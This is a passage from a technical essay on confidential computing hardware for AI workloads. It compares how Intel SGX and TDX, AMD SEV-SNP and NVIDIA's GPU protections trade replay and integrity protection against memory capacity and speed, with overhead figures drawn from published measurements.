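# Confidential computing for AI workloads: how chip designers trade security against speed

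## What confidential computing protects and how its cost is counted

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that keep data hidden from whoever runs a computer, even while the computer is processing it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, defines it as protecting data in use by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Intel added it to its processors with SGX in 2015, and NVIDIA later extended it to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each protection takes up memory, bandwidth or time, so chip designers have had to choose which parts of a machine to protect.

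### Data in use

Encryption has long covered data at rest on a disk and data in transit over a network. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a program decrypts its data before working on it. As Kerner (2026) describes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, a customer's prompt to an AI service crosses the network encrypted, then sits in plaintext in the provider's memory while the model processes it.

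On a rented machine, the provider controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that cloud providers can read the memory of ordinary virtual machines without restriction. For AI workloads, this exposes the user's prompts and replies, as well as the model owner's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that a competitor could copy. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, add the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results that a model stores for the text it has handled so far.

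Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep any of this. Kang (2026) argues in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the provider's software enforces the policy. Kang reports that in November 2026 the security company Dragos found signs of privacy failures at several providers, including on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention offering.

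Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, which would avoid the exposure entirely. But the Consortium's comparison rates its speed as low, against medium to high for confidential computing. Homomorphic encryption also gives no assurance that the machine ran the right program.

### The trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a chip or machine that the hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor and the operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as giving some level of assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code. Those parties include other programs on the machine, its administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access.

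SGX isolates part of a single program, and developers have to restructure the program to use it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software can run inside without changes. An isolated machine of this kind is usually called a confidential virtual machine. In both designs, an encryption engine on the processor encrypts data on its way to main memory and decrypts it on its way back. The hardware holds the keys, and even the most privileged software cannot read them.

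The trust boundary separates the components a user must trust from those the design treats as hostile. The processor, its firmware and the software in the TEE are inside the boundary. The hypervisor, the host's operating system, network cards and disks are outside it. However, ANSSI notes that cloud providers commonly insert their own firmware into a customer's confidential virtual machine, which puts the provider's code inside the boundary.

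Attestation is how a distant user finds out what is really running. The hardware produces a signed report, and a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The user's verifier opens a secure connection and sends a challenge, a value chosen for this one exchange.
2. The machine hands the challenge to its trusted hardware.
3. The hardware gathers measurements, which are short fingerprints of the firmware, settings and software, and signs them together with the challenge.
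4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and looks for its own challenge in the report. An old report would not contain it.

The user should send decryption keys or private data only after that. GPUs attest themselves in a similar way. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process on NVIDIA's H100. The manufacturer burns a unique identity key into each chip, and a security processor inside the GPU appears to produce the report.

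Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is harmless. A serving program inside a genuine TEE could still log every prompt and send the log elsewhere. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that now sells confidential inference, therefore plans to publish its serving software for independent auditors to examine. ANSSI also notes that the attestation report covers the memory loaded at startup, and the host can add more afterwards, so each stage of the boot process has to check the next one before running it. In October 2025, the agency judged that no cloud provider's confidential virtual machines let a customer verify that whole chain.

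### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Encryption provides only one of the properties that matter here. Suppose a hospital program keeps a patient's dose in memory, and today a doctor lowered it from 50 milligrams to 5.

Confidentiality means that an operator who copies the memory cannot learn the dose.

Integrity means the hardware detects altered data. Without it, an operator who cannot read the dose can still change its encrypted bits. The program would then decrypt a meaningless number and might use it.

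Freshness means protection against replay. In a replay, an operator saves an encrypted block and puts it back a day later. The hardware itself produced the block, so it passes any check that only detects alteration, and the program reads the old value.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how encryption protects messages between a processor and a GPU from being read, altered or replayed. The sender encrypts each message with AES-GCM, a standard method that also computes an authentication tag, a check value that nobody can forge without the key. If someone alters the message, the receiver computes a different tag and rejects the message. Each encryption also uses a counter, so the same plaintext never produces the same ciphertext twice. The receiver uses its own count and ignores any count sent with the message, so a replayed message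 fails the check.

Detecting replayed data adds little overhead on a link, where both ends can count messages. Memory has no second endpoint to keep a count, so the processor would need to track the latest version of every block it has written. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore treats integrity, rollback and replay as grey areas, which some vendors count as part of the protection and others do not.

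### Who the attacker is

ANSSI sorts attackers by their position. A tenant rents another virtual machine on the same hardware. A malicious administrator controls the hypervisor and can start, stop or modify workloads. A physical attacker can touch the server, and someone at the manufacturer or in its supply chain might obtain the keys inside the chip. Confidential computing is mainly meant to protect against the administrator. Ordinary virtual machines already separate tenants reasonably well, though confidential ones add another layer of protection. Confidential computing does not protect against a dishonest manufacturer.

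GPUs give the administrator more ways to attack. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can record and change traffic between the processor and the GPU, install different firmware on the GPU, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another.

The published threat models are least consistent on physical attacks. The Consortium includes "basic" attacks, such as monitoring a bus or extracting memory chips while they still hold data, but excludes invasive attacks with electron microscopes. NVIDIA makes a similar distinction. However, ANSSI says that hardware vendors' security targets explicitly exclude physical attacks. In 2025, researchers showed that some attacks on encrypted server memory need only inexpensive equipment.

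All of these sources leave out denial of service, since an operator can always switch the machine off. The case of side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or patterns of memory access, is less clear-cut. The Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that does an extra addition for every 1 in a secret key. Anyone who can measure the chip's power draw can work out the key, even though it never leaves the TEE. Whoever writes the software is partly responsible for preventing such leaks.

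ANSSI concludes that confidential computing makes attacks harder and is worth switching on, but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. This is compatible with the stated position of the Consortium, which aims to make such attacks uneconomic and disclaims absolute security.

### The parts of an AI server

A typical AI server has one or two general-purpose processors (CPUs) and eight GPUs. The CPU runs the operating system and schedules the GPUs' work. Each GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mounted in the same package as the chip, while the CPU uses ordinary memory on the motherboard. PCIe is the standard connection between CPU and GPU. NVLink is NVIDIA's much faster connection between GPUs, and switch chips called NVSwitches join the NVLink connections.

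On a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured about 3,156 gigabytes per second in a test of HBM and about 55 from CPU to GPU over PCIe, both with protection off. Because HBM is so much faster, AI software tries to load the weights once and leave them there.

GPUs normally transfer data by direct memory access (DMA), reading or writing main memory without the CPU copying anything. A confidential virtual machine blocks this because its private memory is closed to devices. Data must instead pass, encrypted, through a shared staging area called the bounce buffer. Commands also cross between the CPU and GPU. The most common is a kernel launch, which tells the GPU to run one function. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) put the number of launches at hundreds to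 thousands for each step of a model's work.

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Prefill largely determines the time to first token, which is the delay before the reply begins. Decode determines the time per output token, also called inter-token latency. Decode steps are short and numerous, so a small fixed delay in each matters more than it would in prefill.

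A model too large for one GPU has to run on several. In tensor parallelism, the most communication-heavy way to split it, every GPU holds a slice of each layer and computes a partial result. In every layer, for every token, the GPUs then perform an all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives each GPU the total. Other arrangements place whole layers or sub-networks on different GPUs and exchange less data.

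### Reading overhead figures

Overhead here means the performance lost by switching protection on. Two common measures are the percentage increase in the time a piece of work takes and the percentage drop in throughput, the amount of work the machine finishes per second. The two percentages differ, and the gap widens as the overhead grows.

If a step takes r times as long, a machine completes 1/r as many steps per second, so throughput falls by a fraction 1 − 1/r. Restoring the original output takes r − 1 extra machines for each original one. In terms of the throughput loss L, that is L/(1 − L) extra machines.

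| Time for the same work | Added time (also extra machines needed) | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 5% | 4.8% |
| 1.25 times | 25% | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 50% | 33% |
| 2 times | 100% | 50% |
| 4 times | 300% | 75% |

Asad and Grunseid report that the serving program vLLM, running on one NVIDIA B200 GPU, produced 1,772 tokens per second with protection off and 1,179 with it on. Each token took 1.50 times as long, throughput fell by 33 percent, and the same output would require 50 percent more hardware. vLLM lost slightly less throughput than a different program, which lost 35 to 39 percent. A reader could easily conclude the opposite, because the paper later describes the vLLM result as "about 50%" next to the other program's throughput loss.

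Converting added delay to lost throughput is only approximate when the two figures come from separate measurements. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential inference, report that confidential computing increased the delay between tokens by 49 percent on one workload. The formula gives a throughput loss of 33 percent, but they measured 30 percent.

It also assumes a fully loaded machine. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 a fixed 1.19 requests per second, throughput fell by only 1.1 percent because the server had enough idle time to absorb the delay. Other workloads running at full load on the same hardware lost up to 28 percent. A low figure from a lightly loaded server is therefore a poor guide to how many machines a busy service would need.

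Small differences in measured overhead may also be noise. Single runs in Asad and Grunseid's main multi-GPU tests varied by about two percentage points. In an early uncontrolled run, one workload's overhead measured 16 percent instead of its true 2 percent because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

### A simple cost model

Arithmetic inside the GPU costs almost nothing extra. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication at 0.998 times its normal speed with protection on. The cost arises where data or commands cross a protected boundary, and a simple formula captures most of it:

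added time = (number of crossings × fixed cost of each) + (bytes moved × added cost per byte)

The fixed overhead is the time spent on preparation, such as setting up the cipher and the staging area, and is the same for messages of any size. For copies over PCIe, Asad and Grunseid measured a cipher setup time of 3 to 6 microseconds and an encryption time of about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte. At that rate, encrypting a 4-kilobyte message takes about 0.4 microseconds, much less than the setup. Encrypting 64 megabytes takes nearly 7 milliseconds, which makes the setup time negligible.

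Which term is larger depends on the workload. Decode moves very little data but crosses the boundary constantly. In the vLLM case above, each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, a difference of 2.28. Asad and Grunseid had separately found that each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, the state in which the GPU's protections are on. The program issued about 185 commands per step, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds, nearly the whole difference. The same delay would add only about 11 percent to a 20-millisecond step, so serving more users at once, which lengthens each step, tends to shrink the percentage.

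Loading a model, by contrast, moves many bytes. Yin and Wang saw the transfer rate from CPU to GPU drop from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. At those rates, 60 gigabytes of weights would take about 5.5 seconds to load instead of 1.1.

However, the formula adds up delays as if nothing else were happening, while AI software normally copies data in the background as the GPU computes. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode these copies block the program that issued them, and copies meant to run in parallel run one at a time. The GPU can then sit idle for much longer than the encryption takes. They conclude that no single overhead percentage applies to every workload, because the slowdown depends on how often a workload moves data across the boundary and how much it moves.

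### Encrypt, fence off or leave outside

A designer has three options for any component. The first is to encrypt its data, which protects against anyone who taps the wires but adds the overhead that the formula describes. The second is to fence it off, leaving the data in plaintext while the hardware refuses requests from outside the TEE. This slows the system very little, but it does nothing against an attacker who can reach the memory cells or wires directly. The third is to leave the component outside the protection and make sure that it only ever handles ciphertext.

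A confidential GPU server combines all three. Main memory and the PCIe link carry encrypted data. HBM is unencrypted, but access to it is restricted. Gu and colleagues explain that this is acceptable under the threat model because an attacker would have to open the chip's package to probe the memory, with a high chance of destroying the chip. The bounce buffer is outside the protected memory, so the host can read it, but it contains only ciphertext.

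Leaving a component outside the trust boundary can also disable a useful function. An NVSwitch can normally do the additions of an all-reduce as the data passes through, which reduces the GPUs' work and traffic. On Blackwell, the switch is outside the trust boundary and cannot decrypt the data, so in confidential mode the GPUs have to do the additions themselves, as Verma and Drean explain.

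## 2015 to 2023: processors give up replay protection for larger and faster protected memory

Intel first shipped SGX in 2015, in its Skylake processors. Its designers trusted nothing outside the processor package, not even the memory chips on the motherboard. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the hardware unit that protects data in those chips. The engine keeps the data confidential and protects it against tampering and replay, but by default it covers only 128 megabytes of memory.

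The server processors that Intel and AMD have sold since 2021 protect hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Their designers left out the data structure used to detect replay, so these processors do not detect when someone with access to the memory chips puts back old data.

### SGX's memory encryption engine

SGX calls the protected part of a program an enclave, and the processor measures the enclave's code for attestation while loading it. Gueron explains how an attacker could defeat attestation if the memory had no replay protection. The attacker would load a forged enclave, record its encrypted memory, then load the genuine enclave and overwrite its memory with the recording. The processor would keep reporting the genuine enclave's identity while running the forged code.

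Data moves between the processor and main memory in lines of 64 bytes. For each protected line, the engine keeps two extra values in main memory: a 56-bit version, which is a counter that changes at every write, and a 56-bit check value, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

The engine encrypts with AES, the standard cipher, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time. It uses AES in counter mode, which means that AES never touches the data directly. The engine encrypts the line's address and version, then combines the result with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that flips a data bit wherever the other input has a 1. A line contains four 16-byte blocks, numbered j = 0 to 3:

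ciphertext(j) = plaintext(j) XOR AES(key; address, j, version)

Repeating the XOR recovers the plaintext. Writing the same data twice to the same address produces two unrelated ciphertexts because the version changes at every write.

For the check value, the engine splits the encrypted line into eight 8-byte pieces, c0 to c7, and multiplies each by its own secret number, k0 to k7. It adds the products and hides the sum behind another AES output:

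check value = (c0·k0 + c1·k1 + … + c7·k7) XOR AES(second key; address, version), cut to 56 bits

The multiplication and addition follow the rules of a finite field, a number system that suits cheap hardware.

These two steps alone do not prevent replay. An operator could restore an old line with its old version and check value, and all three would match. The engine therefore protects the versions too. It stores eight versions in each 64-byte line, along with a check value computed from a counter one level higher. Eight of those counters share another line, which depends on a counter higher still. After four such levels in main memory, the chain ends in 4 kilobytes of storage on the processor chip. This structure is an integrity tree, and the counters on the chip are its root.

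A protected read goes as follows:

1. The engine fetches the encrypted line, its check value and the line that contains its version.
2. It recomputes the check value from the ciphertext, address and version, and compares the result with the stored one.
3. It fetches the counter above the version and uses it to check the line of versions. It repeats this level by level until it reaches the root.
4. If everything matches, the engine decrypts the data and passes it to the processor's cache. If anything differs, it discards the data and locks the memory controller. The machine hangs until someone reboots it, and the engine then generates new keys.

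A write starts with the same checks. The engine then advances the version and every counter above it, encrypts the data under the new version, and recomputes the check values along the path. The initial checks matter because eight counters share each check value. If the engine skipped these checks, an attacker could put back an old counter for a neighbouring line just before the write, and the engine would compute a valid new check value over it.

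If the operator in the hospital example restores the line with the old 50-milligram dose, the operator must restore the old version too, or the line fails its check. But saving the new dose also advanced the counter above the version, so the old versions now fail their check. The operator can keep restoring old counters up the tree until the final check, which fails because it uses a counter on the chip that has also advanced.

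Each guess at a check value has a 1 in 2^56 chance of succeeding, and each failure forces a reboot. Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about 2 million years on average, even at only a millisecond per attempt. The engine does not hide access patterns, so an observer can see which lines change and when. Gueron states that preventing this was not an objective.

### What the engine cost

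If the engine has nothing cached, one memory read becomes six: the data, its check value, and four lines of versions and counters. To reduce these extra reads, the engine has a small cache of its own for versions and counters. It stops climbing the tree as soon as it finds a value there, because it has already verified that value. If the version itself is in the cache, the read takes only two memory accesses.

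Gueron measured the effect by running a Go-playing program from a standard benchmark suite on ten inputs, inside and outside an enclave. The engine reduced performance by 2.2 to 14 percent, averaging 5.5 percent. The slowdown depended on how often the program needed data outside the processor's main cache, because the engine acts only on traffic to and from memory. The test was favourable because the whole enclave fitted in protected memory and did no input or output. According to *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019), earlier evaluations had found the overhead acceptable for sequential access but as much as tenfold for random access.

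The size limit caused greater losses. Of the 128 megabytes, 96 held data, 24 held versions and check values, and the tree and some unused gaps took up the rest. Applications could use about 93.5 megabytes in practice.

When an enclave needs more protected memory than is available, the operating system must move 4-kilobyte pages out to ordinary memory and back, a process called paging. The processor encrypts each page before it leaves and verifies it when it returns. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) reports an average of 12,000 processor cycles for evicting one page. *VAULT* (Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian, 2018) puts the whole swap at about 40,000 cycles, including the time to leave the enclave, run the operating system and return. Reading data already in protected memory takes about 200 cycles.

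A language model with 60 gigabytes of weights is more than 600 times the size of this protected memory. Loading all the weights for each token would require about 15 million page swaps. At 40,000 cycles per swap on a 3-gigahertz core, that would take more than three minutes per token.

### Why the tree did not grow

Intel could have enlarged the protected region by adding levels to the tree. In an eight-way tree, each extra level covers eight times as much memory:

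levels = log₈(protected bytes ÷ 64), rounded up

128 megabytes of memory contains 2^21 lines of 64 bytes. Since 2^21 is 8^7, the tree needs 7 levels. One terabyte contains 2^34 lines, whose base-8 logarithm is about 11.3, so it needs 12. These counts assume the tree narrows to a single line at the top. SGX's actual tree is shorter because its 4 kilobytes of on-chip storage hold an entire level, so it doesn't need the two levels above.

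The table below applies the formula to a simple tree with only its top line on the chip. The fourth column assumes a program that reads memory at random and an 8-megabyte cache that holds as many complete upper levels of the tree as fit.

| Protected memory | Levels | Memory accesses per read, nothing cached | Memory accesses per read, upper levels cached | Space for counters and check values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
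| 128 MB | 7 | 8 | 3 | 34 MB |
| 64 GB | 10 | 11 | 6 | 17 GB |
| 1 TB | 12 | 13 | 7 | 274 GB |

The counters and check values take up space equal to about 27 percent of the data they protect, whatever its size. The counters need 1/8 of the data's size, plus 1/64, plus 1/512 and so on, which adds up to 1/7, and the check values need another 1/8. Protecting 128 megabytes of data therefore takes 34 megabytes, which few buyers would notice, but protecting 1 terabyte takes 274 gigabytes, which accounts for a large part of the cost of a server's memory.

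Caching helps less as memory grows. For 128 megabytes of data, every level except the lowest fits in the 8-megabyte cache. For a terabyte, the five lowest levels do not fit, and the lowest alone occupies 128 gigabytes. Programs that read memory in order do much better than the figures in the table, because one line of versions covers eight neighbouring lines of data.

Taassori and colleagues point out that a processor could fetch all the levels at once and start using the data before the checks finish. This would hide most of the delay, but the extra fetches would still use memory bandwidth, and most enterprise systems already run their memory channels near capacity. Writes need nearly twice as much extra bandwidth as reads, because the processor must read each counter and then write it back.

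Taassori and colleagues simulated a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory running programs from two benchmark suites. With SGX's small protected region and paging, the programs took 5.55 times as long as without protection (an 82 percent loss of throughput). Extending SGX's tree over all of memory removed the paging, but the programs still took 1.71 times as long as without protection (a 42 percent loss), and the tree and check values took up about a quarter of the memory.

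Their own design puts up to 64 smaller counters in each line, which shortens the tree for 64 gigabytes from 10 levels to 7. It also compresses data to make room for check values. However, small counters run out sooner, and the processor must then re-encrypt up to 64 lines at once. With this design, the programs took 1.5 times as long (a 33 percent loss of speed), and 4.7 percent of memory capacity was lost. The simulated machine had a single memory channel, so a modern server with many channels might lose less. Even so, the results suggest that a better tree would have reduced the overhead but left much of it in place.

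Intel's engineers removed the tree. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that customers had begun to put whole applications inside enclaves. Adding on-chip storage would have increased the protected memory only in proportion, and the engineers considered the memory needed for more tree levels "onerous". They attribute SGX's slowdown mainly to the bandwidth used to fetch the tree. They expected that removing it would leave only a small encryption delay on each memory operation, but they give no measurements.

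### AES-XTS: encryption without stored counters

Counter mode is unsafe without versions. Two values written to the same address would be combined with the same AES output, and anyone who XORed the two ciphertexts would cancel that output and see exactly which bits differ. Server processors therefore use AES-XTS, in which AES encrypts the data itself. The memory controller first encrypts the address to produce a value called the tweak, and adjusts the tweak for each 16-byte block. It then XORs the tweak with the data before and after encryption:

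ciphertext(j) = AES(key; plaintext(j) XOR tweak(j)) XOR tweak(j)

The controller already has the keys and the address when it reads a line, so it can decrypt the data without fetching anything else. The design therefore drops the versions and the tree that protected them. Because the tweak depends on the address, equal data at different addresses encrypts differently, and a line that an attacker moves to another address decrypts to nonsense.

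At any one address, however, the encryption is deterministic. If the dose goes from 50 milligrams to 5 and back to 50, and nothing else in its 16-byte block changes, the third ciphertext is identical to the first. An observer can tell, without decrypting anything, that the old value has returned. The old ciphertext also remains valid, so a copy replayed at the same address decrypts correctly.

In *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, Intel (2026) acknowledges that an observer can build a dictionary of ciphertexts for each block. It says AES-XTS protects against physical attackers who see the ciphertext only once, such as someone who removes a server's memory modules and reads them elsewhere. Software can reduce the leak by mixing new random data into a block at every write, but this takes extra storage.

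Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited deterministic encryption with inexpensive equipment in 2025. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, calls it "a step back" from the original SGX and attributes the change to the goal of raising the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

### AMD: a record of who owns each page

AMD's confidential virtual machines never used an integrity tree. The first version, SEV (2016), encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. SEV-ES (2017) also encrypts the processor's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over. *AMD SEV-SNP: Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (AMD, 2020) describes the hypervisor that these versions assumed as "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it might contain bugs but was not trying to attack its guests.

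A malicious hypervisor could still overwrite encrypted memory with junk or put back an old page without any keys. It also controlled address translation, which maps a virtual machine's own page numbers to physical pages. By changing that mapping, it could make the machine read the wrong page.

SEV-SNP, which arrived in AMD's server processors in 2021, prevents these attacks with the Reverse Map Table. For each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, the table records which virtual machine owns the page, the page number that machine should use for it, and whether the machine has accepted it. Only special processor instructions and AMD's security firmware can change the table.

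Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, trace what happens when a hypervisor tries to swap a page:

1. The virtual machine stores a secret in its page A, which is in physical page X. The entry for X names the machine as owner, gives the number A, and marks the page as accepted.
2. The hypervisor assigns physical page Y to the same machine, also as page A. The hardware always marks a newly assigned page as not accepted.
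3. The hypervisor changes the address translation so that A leads to Y.
4. The virtual machine reads A. The processor finds that nobody has accepted Y and raises an exception.
5. The virtual machine had already accepted A once, so it knows that the hypervisor has interfered, and it should shut down.

The last step depends on the guest's software. If the guest accepted the page a second time, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y at any time.

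The hypervisor cannot replay an old page because it would have to write to memory it does not own, and the processor blocks the write. The hardware never needs to check whether the data is current, because only the owner can change it through the processor.

The table uses far less memory than a tree and slows reads less. Each entry takes 16 bytes and covers 4,096 bytes of memory, so the table occupies 0.4 percent of memory, or 4 gigabytes per terabyte. The processor checks the entry when it translates an address and keeps the result with the cached translation, so most reads need no additional memory access.

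The processor does not check the hypervisor's reads, since the hypervisor would get only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, and researchers used changes in the ciphertext to work out what virtual machines were doing. On newer processors, AMD added an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. Asad and colleagues note that a virtual machine can refuse to start without it.

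None of these checks apply to someone who connects equipment directly to the memory bus, because that traffic does not pass through the processor's address translation. AMD put such attacks out of scope in 2020, arguing that they are very complex and require significant local access and resources. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a 2021 presentation by AMD's Singh, also excludes attacks on data buses in a running system. AMD kept this position after the attacks of 2025 and said it planned no mitigation.

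### Intel: SGX on servers and TDX

In 2021, Intel brought SGX to its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, which support servers with several sockets. SGX processors had always kept enclaves apart through access checks and encrypted them all with the same key, so Intel could replace the memory encryption without changing how enclaves work.

However, the old tree had also stopped some software attacks. A server's memory controller can be configured to map two addresses to the same physical memory (aliasing). Malicious software could use the second address to bypass the access checks and alter or replay an enclave's data. The tree would have detected the change at the next read.

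Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements. The first is a marker bit. Server memory has spare bits for error-correcting codes, which repair data when a memory cell fails, and Intel uses one of these bits per line to record whether an enclave wrote the line. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The second replacement is a startup test. Before SGX becomes available, trusted firmware checks whether any two protected addresses lead to the same memory, which the marker bit cannot detect.

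These measures keep out hostile software, but the paper's own comparison shows that the server version lost its integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. A physical attacker can restore an old line with its marker bit, and the processor will accept it.

Intel did keep full replay protection on the link between processor sockets, where SGX traffic uses counter-based encryption with integrity checks. This method doesn't need a tree on a link.

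TDX, which reached the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors in 2023, extends similar protections to whole virtual machines. Each machine gets its own AES-XTS key, and a small Intel-signed program called the TDX module controls which memory belongs to which machine. The module plays much the same part as AMD's ownership table. TDX has two modes for protecting memory:

- Logical integrity stores one ownership bit per line, much like the server version of SGX.
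- Cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit check value per line, which the processor computes from the ciphertext, the address and the ownership bit.

The hypervisor can still overwrite a TDX virtual machine's memory. AMD's hardware blocks such a write, but Intel's allows it and clears the memory line's ownership bit. When the virtual machine next reads the line, the processor detects the mismatch, which terminates the virtual machine, according to Intel's white paper on TDX.

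The check value detects changes made without an ordinary write. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, software reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in the row beside it. The ownership bit might not change, but the check value would almost certainly no longer match. A random change has a 1 in 2^28 chance of passing, or about 1 in 268 million. This 28-bit check is far weaker than SGX's original 56-bit check, though each failed check still terminates the machine.

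Intel stores the check value in the memory's error-correction bits, so the processor receives it along with the data and needs no extra bandwidth. This leaves fewer bits for correcting errors, which makes the server less reliable. Intel notes that not all of its chips support this method for every type of memory.

A check value without a version cannot show whether data is current. Someone with physical access can save a memory line with its check value and restore both later, and the two will still match. Intel states that neither mode detects this replay.

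### What each design stops

The table compares the designs as their makers describe them. A "hostile hypervisor" here attacks only through software.

| Design | Hostile hypervisor reads memory | Hostile hypervisor alters or replays memory | Physical tampering with memory | Physical replay of old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX with integrity tree (2015) | Prevented | Detected | Detected | Detected |
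| SEV and SEV-ES (2016–2017) | Prevented | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| SEV-SNP (2021) | Prevented | Prevented or detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| SGX on server Xeons (2021) | Prevented | Prevented or detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| TDX, logical integrity (2023) | Prevented | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity (2023) | Prevented | Detected | Partly detected | Not detected |

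The newer designs still protect against replay by software, because the hypervisor cannot restore an old page unnoticed. They do this by controlling who may write to memory, but that control does not extend beyond the processor's pins. Only the original SGX checked the data itself against a record that outsiders could not reach.

This trade suited cloud customers who mainly fear a compromised hypervisor or a dishonest remote administrator, because they lost little and gained enough protected memory for a real workload. But customers who distrust the people with access to the server room lost the only defence that memory encryption offered against active tampering.

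### How much faster the newer designs are

AMD (2016) promised that its memory encryption would have "minimal performance impact". Later measurements support this for programs that mostly compute. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a test program took on average 0.77 percent longer in an SEV-SNP virtual machine than in an ordinary one. This is well below the 5.5 percent that Gueron measured for SGX, but the programs were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

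Input and output are slower because the machine has to copy data through the bounce buffer and often has to stop while the hypervisor handles a request. These delays add up in programs that constantly exchange data with a network card, a disk or a GPU. A small compute test is also a poor predictor of how fast language models will run, because they read gigabytes of weights for every token and so depend much more on memory speed. Researchers have measured language models separately since 2024.

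### The processor flaws of 2018

Memory encryption does not protect data inside the processor, where the caches hold plaintext. In 2018, researchers found that attackers could read some of this data through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it should and discards the results if it should not. The discarded instructions leave traces in the cache, which an attacker can detect by timing later reads. Meltdown, disclosed that January, allowed ordinary programs to read the operating system's memory on most Intel processors. Foreshadow, disclosed in August, read the contents of SGX enclaves and exposed the keys that SGX used for attestation. The first fixes were in software and made the machines slower. To stop Meltdown, operating systems removed most of their own memory from each program's address tables, so the processor had to switch tables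 at every call to the operating system and again on return. This slowed databases and other programs that made frequent calls, but had little effect on programs that mostly did arithmetic. Against Foreshadow, Intel updated its processors' built-in code to clear the innermost cache whenever the processor left an enclave, so the next program had to fetch its data again. Some cloud operators also turned off hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once. Intel later built fixes for both flaws into its chips, including the Xeon processors it released in 2019, so those chips did not need the software workarounds.

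## 2018 to 2023: the first confidential GPU leaves its own memory unencrypted

SGX and AMD's early confidential virtual machines did not cover GPUs. To use a GPU, a protected program had to hand its data to the driver, the software that controls the GPU, and the operator controlled the driver. Two research systems, Graviton in 2018 and Telekine in 2020, addressed this problem. In 2023, NVIDIA released a confidential mode for its H100, the first commercial GPU to have one. All three encrypt data only on the path between the CPU and GPU, and rely on access control to protect the GPU's memory.

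### Graviton: a GPU that does not trust its driver

A GPU driver normally decides which program can use which part of GPU memory. An operator who controls the driver can therefore map one customer's data into another program's memory and read it. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed moving this control to the GPU itself.

The GPU's designers rejected an encryption engine with an integrity tree, as in SGX, because it would take up too much of the GPU's memory capacity and bandwidth. They also rejected SGX's checks during address translation, because GPUs slow down badly when translation takes longer. Instead, they put the GPU's memory inside the trust boundary. In a server GPU, the wires between the processor and its memory run through a thin layer of silicon inside the package, which makes them harder to attack than the copper traces on the motherboard that connect a CPU to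 its memory.

Most of Graviton's changes are in the command processor, the unit that receives commands from the CPU and passes them to the rest of the GPU. The driver still chooses where to put data, but only the command processor can change the GPU's address tables. It records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page in an 8-byte entry, and these entries take up about 0.2 percent of memory. It assigns a page to a protected program only if the page is free. To release the page, the program's software erases it and sends an authorization code that nobody else can compute. AMD's Reverse Map Table later did a similar job for main memory.

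In Graviton, the CPU sent encrypted commands and data to the GPU. The GPUs of the time had no suitable encryption hardware, so Graviton decrypted data with an ordinary GPU program. Copying 64 megabytes took 177 milliseconds instead of 11. Decrypting the data on the GPU took 88 of those milliseconds and computing check values on the CPU took another 52, because neither chip had special instructions for its task.

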